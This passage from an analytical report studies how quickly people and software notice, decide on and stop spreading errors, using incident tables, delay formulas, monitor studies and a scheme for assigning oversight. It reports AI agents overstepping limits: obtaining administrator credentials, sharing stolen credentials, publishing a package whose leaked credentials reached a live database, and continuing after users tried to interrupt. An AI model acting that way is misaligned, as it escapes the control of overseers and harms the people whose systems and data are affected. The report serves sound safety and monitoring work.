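| Cloudflare, February 2026 | Steady rate | 25% of targets in 50 min | 17 min | 50 min | Over 4 h to restore the last addresses | Unknown |
| Axios, March 2026 | Pull | First outside run after 89 s | 16 min before release | About 3 h | Infected machines, saved copies | Machine |
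| TanStack, May 2026 | Pull, then self-copying | First outside run within 80 s | 29 min | Later that evening | Stolen credential used after 60 h | Disputed |
| Claude's PyPI package, 2026 | Pull | 15 systems in about 1 h | Within 1 h | Within 1 h | Stolen credentials used on a live database | Machine |
| Notes at OpenAI, 2026 | Self-copying | 53 agents in 3 h (July) | About 14 days | 54 days, then a relapse | A trained model, cached files | Person |

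Ten cases are too few to give a typical oversight delay, and the companies at fault supplied most of the reported times. The cases are also famous, and errors that a monitor stops within a minute rarely make the news, so the table probably makes oversight look slower than it usually is. The absence of errors that nobody has noticed has the opposite effect. Four of the accounts leave it unclear whether a person or a machine noticed the error first, so the table does not show whether machines usually notice errors before people do.

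Google's outage is only one case, but it is well documented and proves that a push can finish before anyone could respond. Every stop in the table with an exact time took at least 40 minutes, although Cloudflare's outage of December 2025, which is not in the table, ended in 25.

### Which part of the delay was longest

One objection to worrying about how fast alarms are is that slow decisions did more damage. OpenAI's staff knew about the notes for 40 of the 54 days before the first stop. According to OpenAI, agents obtained administrator credentials for the package store on 26 June, a day before the alert that responders decided not to act on. If responders had stopped the test on the day of the alert, the agents would have controlled the store for about one day instead of nine.

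The objection fits that case well, but other cases had different bottlenecks.

| Case | Noticing | Deciding | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, June 2025 | 2 min | 8 min | 30 min |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | 3 min | 126 min | 47 min |
| TanStack, May 2026 | 29 min | 40 min to ask npm for removal | Hours |
| Notes at OpenAI, 2026 | 14 days | 40 days | Under 1 day |
| Anthropic's hacking tests, 2026 | About 3 months | Same day | Same day |

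The delay in the last row starts at the earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July. Anthropic stopped its tests on the day it found evidence of the incidents, so almost all of the delay came before it noticed them. TanStack's maintainers depended on npm to delete the files. Faster decisions would have helped Cloudflare and OpenAI most, but made little difference to Google or Anthropic.

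Public timelines probably also exaggerate the share of delay that comes from decisions, because nobody records how long an error went undetected if it was never found.

Late detection can also make the response take longer. *CENTRY* (2026), a mathematical model for monitoring AI risk, includes a theorem that splits the expected time to containment into detection time and response time. The limit on response time grows with how far the risk already exceeds its permitted level when the response begins. The theorem assumes that the response is effective from the moment of detection, which was not true at OpenAI.

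### The longest permitted delay

If an operator decides that an error may affect at most $B$ machines, the growth formulas given earlier determine how long the operator can take to stop it.

For a pull, with $r$ downloads a minute and a share $p$ of them taking the bad version, the longest permitted delay is

$$D_{max} = \frac{B}{r\,p}.$$

For a self-copying error that starts on one machine and doubles every $d$ minutes, it is

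$$D_{max} = d \log_2 B.$$

A doubling time of 5 minutes and a limit of 100 machines give 5 × 6.64, or about 33 minutes. The next table applies the same limit of 100 to several cases, counting whatever the error affected in each.

| Case | Rate | Longest permitted delay |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer | Doubles every 8.5 s | 56 s |
| Cloudflare's address deletions | 22 a minute | 4.5 min |
| Invented package | 20 bad installs a minute | 5 min |
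| Invented self-copying error | Doubles every 5 min | 33 min |
| OpenAI agents' message board, July | Doubles every 31 min | 3 h 26 min |
| Code Red | Doubles every 37 min | 4 h 6 min |
| Claude's PyPI package | 15 an hour | 6 h 40 min |

Raising the limit $B$ extends the permitted delay much less for a self-copying error than for a pull. Going from 100 to 1,000 multiplies the delay for a pull by ten, but adds only 17 minutes for an error that doubles every 5 minutes.

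If the error starts on $k$ machines at once, the permitted delay falls to $d \log_2(B/k)$. The worm that began with 42 TanStack packages doubled about every two and a half hours, so at that rate it would have reached 100 packages in roughly 3 hours. That estimate is a poor guide to when responders needed to act, because the worm grew in jumps. One publisher accounted for 65 of the infected packages, enough to take the total from 42 past 100 in a single step.

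For a push to $N$ machines, the limit sets the size of the first stage, and the wait after it must again cover the whole oversight delay:

$$f \leq \frac{B}{N}, \qquad W \geq t_{detect} + t_{decide} + t_{stop}.$$

With 10,000 servers, a limit of 100 affected servers and Google's response time of 40 minutes, the first stage can cover at most 1% of servers, and the wait before the next stage must be at least 40 minutes. Detection time includes the time a fault takes to appear, so a safe wait for Azure's driver fault, which crashed machines after 24 to 72 hours, would have been more than three days.

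These formulas count machines affected before the stop. If the harm continues until owners clean up, the operator should set a limit $M$ on total machine-time and convert it. When owners clean up half the remaining copies every $h$ days,

$$B = \frac{M}{1.44\,h}.$$

If half the copies are removed every three days, a limit of 500 machine-days allows about 115 bad installs. At 20 installs a minute, the registry would have to act within 6 minutes.

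### Thirty minutes to notice and thirty to decide

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets targets that allow a total of one hour after a monitor flags the activity. This calculation assumes the best case, in which the monitor flags it immediately.

The response to the TanStack attack nearly met such deadlines. A public report appeared after 29 minutes, and the maintainers took their first precautions 20 minutes later. By then the attacker had long since finished publishing, and TanStack still had to wait for npm to delete the files. Noticing a problem and deciding to stop it within an hour is of limited use if another organisation has to carry out the decision.

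A real stop after an hour would still have helped other publishers. At its average rate, the worm would have grown from 42 packages to about 55 in that time, compared with the 169 it eventually reached. Because it grew in jumps, the actual number could have been much higher or lower.

For Claude's PyPI package, whether a one-hour response would have been fast enough depends on when the hour starts. An hour counted from publication ends at about the time PyPI removed the package, after all 15 installs. But the model reached the real internet at action 30 and published the package at about action 1,400. Anthropic says its runs took 10 to 34 hours, which works out to 19 to 65 seconds an action. If an alert at action 30 had led to a stop an hour later, the run would have ended between about actions 85 and 220, while the model was still trying to open an account.

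The OpenAI timeline gives a similar result. When agents started a new message board in July, the number taking part doubled every 31 minutes. Stopping them an hour after the first message would have limited the number who posted to about four, instead of the roughly 1,200 who eventually did. But agents shared live credentials on the board within 26 minutes of extracting them from Hugging Face, so a one-hour response would have been too slow to prevent that.

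A one-hour response is therefore fast enough for these two agent incidents only if the monitor reacts to an early sign, such as unexpected internet access, rather than waiting for the harmful action.

### When no delay is short enough

If the fastest available response takes longer than $D_{max}$, the operator has to prevent the action from taking effect or slow its spread. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* calls this problem "intervention latency". It recommends pausing a consequential action before it reaches an outside system, because monitoring afterwards cannot prevent the action's effects if the response comes too late.

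Irreversible harm often leaves no time to respond, because the acceptable number of cases is zero. Installs of Claude's package averaged one every four minutes. If installs happened at random, the chance of no installs in $D$ minutes was $e^{-D/4}$. For a 95% chance that nobody installed the package, PyPI would have had to remove it within 12 seconds.

An attempt to stop an agent can also fail. Wang and colleagues distinguish between cases where people see a problem but have no time to act and cases where they act but do not regain control. In 17 of 42 cases, the interaction continued after users tried to interrupt it, and the time needed to stop such an agent has no upper limit.

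Approval does not always require a person. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a coding agent that may be secretly working against its developers. To deal with slow human response, it proposes holding the agent's code until it passes a review, so the speed of the release process is what matters. If somebody finds a problem later, the developers trace everything the agent has contributed since its last clean state, remove those contributions from every build and check them again.

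The alternative is to slow the system until people can keep up. If people need an hour to respond and the limit is 100, a program that deletes addresses could be allowed 100 deletions an hour. A self-copying error would have to be slowed until it took at least 9 minutes to double.

Slowing a push evenly is inefficient. A push to 10,000 machines would have to take 100 hours, or just over four days, to reach no more than 100 machines in the first hour. Sending it to 1% of the machines, waiting an hour and then sending it to the rest gives the same protection in little more than an hour, if the first stage triggers the fault.

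### How quickly software can respond

In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) propose the time from detection to containment as one criterion for judging whether AI is safe to use in critical infrastructure. Few studies have measured this time for agents.

Zhan and colleagues tested Airlock, a program that records which agent reads what and uses the record to contain errors. In their workflow tests, a late alert typically came when the error had reached 48% of the tasks it would eventually affect. Only 1 of 76 preventable harmful actions was already queued, so cancelling the queue would have stopped only that one. The other 75 would have come from work that agents had not yet done.

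They compared Airlock with the standard controls in A2A, Google's system for connecting agents:

| Response to the alert | Runs with no further harm | At-risk healthy work kept |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| Cancel every agent | 42 of 42 | None |
| Airlock, pausing all affected work | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, blocking selected actions | 42 of 42 | 100% |

The percentages are medians. In the main tests, the selective version took a median of 0.18 seconds to confirm that its block was in place. The experimenters supplied most of the alerts themselves, so this figure mainly measures the time to stop the problem and leaves out the time to notice it. The figure also depends on the size of the system. With 63 sites, the records arrived 52 to 91 seconds late, and further harm occurred in 21 of 22 runs.

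In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) measured the time monitors take to notice a harmful action, counting an agent's steps instead of minutes. They used AI models to write records of coding agents at work, and some records contained a harmful action at a known step. Each monitor read the records one step at a time. A monitor based on a language model caught 95% of the harmful runs, and 89% of those detections came at the harmful step or within three steps after it. A monitor with 847 fixed patterns caught 86%, but only 23% of its detections came in that window, no better than chance. On average, it raised the alarm five steps too early, on harmless code.

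Three steps would have taken about one to three minutes at the pace of Claude's PyPI run, but would have been too many at PocketOS, where a single command deleted the database. The language-model monitor usually flagged the harmful step itself, and because it read each step before the agent carried it out, it could in principle have blocked such a command. All of its detections of destructive actions came within the window, but only 78% of its detections of private data leaks did, and a leak is harder to undo than a deletion with a good backup. However, each category had only about 18 harmful runs, and the records were tidier than those of real agents.

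Fast detection makes it practical for software to act before a person does. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that the safest design is sometimes a machine that stops itself and only then calls a person, because a person at the stop button is often the part of the system most likely to fail.

If software also tries to correct the problem, a late response can make things worse. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) models a gap $\Delta$ in an agent's behaviour that other parts of the system try to close:

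$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt} = (k-\gamma)\,\Delta(t-\tau)$$

Here $k$ is the tendency of the gap to grow, $\gamma$ is the strength of the correction and $\tau$ is the reaction delay. If $\gamma$ is greater than $k$, the gap shrinks only when

$$\tau < \frac{\pi}{2(\gamma-k)}.$$

For example, if $\gamma - k$ is 0.1 per minute, the delay can be at most about 16 minutes. With a longer delay, each correction responds to a state that has already changed, and the system swings further each time. Doubling $\gamma - k$ halves the permitted delay, so stronger automatic repairs need more recent information. The swings resemble Amazon's outage of October 2025, when an automatic system repeatedly removed and restored machines. However, nobody has yet tested the model on records from real systems.

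### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, and its monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, producing 1,000 false alarms. Reviewing these at 10 minutes each would take about 167 hours, or a full eight-hour day for 21 people. Having people approve every action instead, at one minute each, would take more than 2,000 people.

The 0.1% rate is lower than the best monitor in StepShield achieved. That monitor raised a false alarm in 5.6% of harmless runs, which averaged about 13 steps. At that rate, a million actions would produce about 4,400 false alarms and 735 hours of review.

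False alarms also lengthen the oversight delay, because a real alarm has to wait its turn. If 1,000 alarms arrive at random over 24 hours and each takes an average of 10 minutes, they keep 6.9 reviewers busy at all times. Standard queueing theory gives the average wait before a review begins, assuming that review times vary widely:

| Reviewers on duty | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
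| 7 | 99% | 2 h 56 min |
| 8 | 87% | 6 min |
| 9 | 77% | 2 min |

Seven reviewers would miss a 30-minute deadline most of the time, even though they look sufficient on paper. Reid and colleagues warn that oversight can saturate in this way when many agents interact. To meet the deadline, a company therefore needs reviewers who are idle for part of their shift, which managers may find hard to justify in a quiet month.

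Felicia and colleagues assumed that 8.1% of runs were harmful. At that rate, 60% of their best monitor's alarms would be real. If only one run in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be real.

Companies can reduce the amount of human review by choosing agents whose mistakes are easier to pick out. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

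They can also make each pause less disruptive. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends tracking which planned actions depend on one another, so that an agent waiting for approval of one action can continue with unrelated work. An average wait of 6 minutes then delays only that action and those that depend on it.

Automatic screening can also reduce the number of alarms that reach people, but it takes computing power. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much as the model activity it monitors.

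### Choosing between approval, automatic stop and later review

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that payments, deletions, changes to permissions and messages to outsiders do not all need the same oversight, but that developers should explicitly assign a form of oversight to each. The calculations above suggest a way to do so:

1. Estimate the harm if nobody intervened. If it would stay within the limit $B$, let the agent act and review a sample later.
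2. Otherwise, calculate the longest permitted delay from how the error would spread. Where nobody could undo the harm, treat the permitted delay as zero.
3. If people reliably respond within that time in practice drills, let the agent act and have a person review the alerts.
4. If only software can respond in time, use an automatic stop that then calls a person.
5. If neither can, require approval before the action takes effect, or slow the action down until one of the earlier steps applies.

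| Action | Reach and speed | Can it be undone? | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a draft in the agent's own folder | One machine | Yes | Later review |
| Withdrawing customers' addresses | Thousands, at 22 a minute | Mostly | Automatic stop at a set number |
| Changing a setting on every server | All of them, in seconds | Usually | Stages, with an automatic stop between them |
| Deleting a live database | One target, in seconds | Only with a waiting period or separate backup | A waiting period, or else approval |
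| Publishing a public package | First install within about 90 seconds | Not if it leaks credentials | Automatic scan before release |
| Sending private data to an outsider | Immediate | No | Approval by a person |

The limit must apply to an agent's actions in total. Each deletion by Cloudflare's program, for example, would have passed if checked individually. Copies of the same agent also need to share one limit, because they may all make the same mistake. If 20 copies can each affect 100 machines, the real limit is 2,000 machines.

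The calculation in step 2 requires a guess about how fast the error will spread. If it doubles twice as fast as expected, the permitted delay is half as long. Without a good estimate, it is safer to use the fastest rate the system allows.

Operators can also easily misjudge how an error will spread. Few people would have classed the first note in OpenAI's package store, a request for a missing file, as something that could replicate. Operators should therefore classify an action by what the system makes possible, including whether other agents can read what an agent writes and so repeat it.
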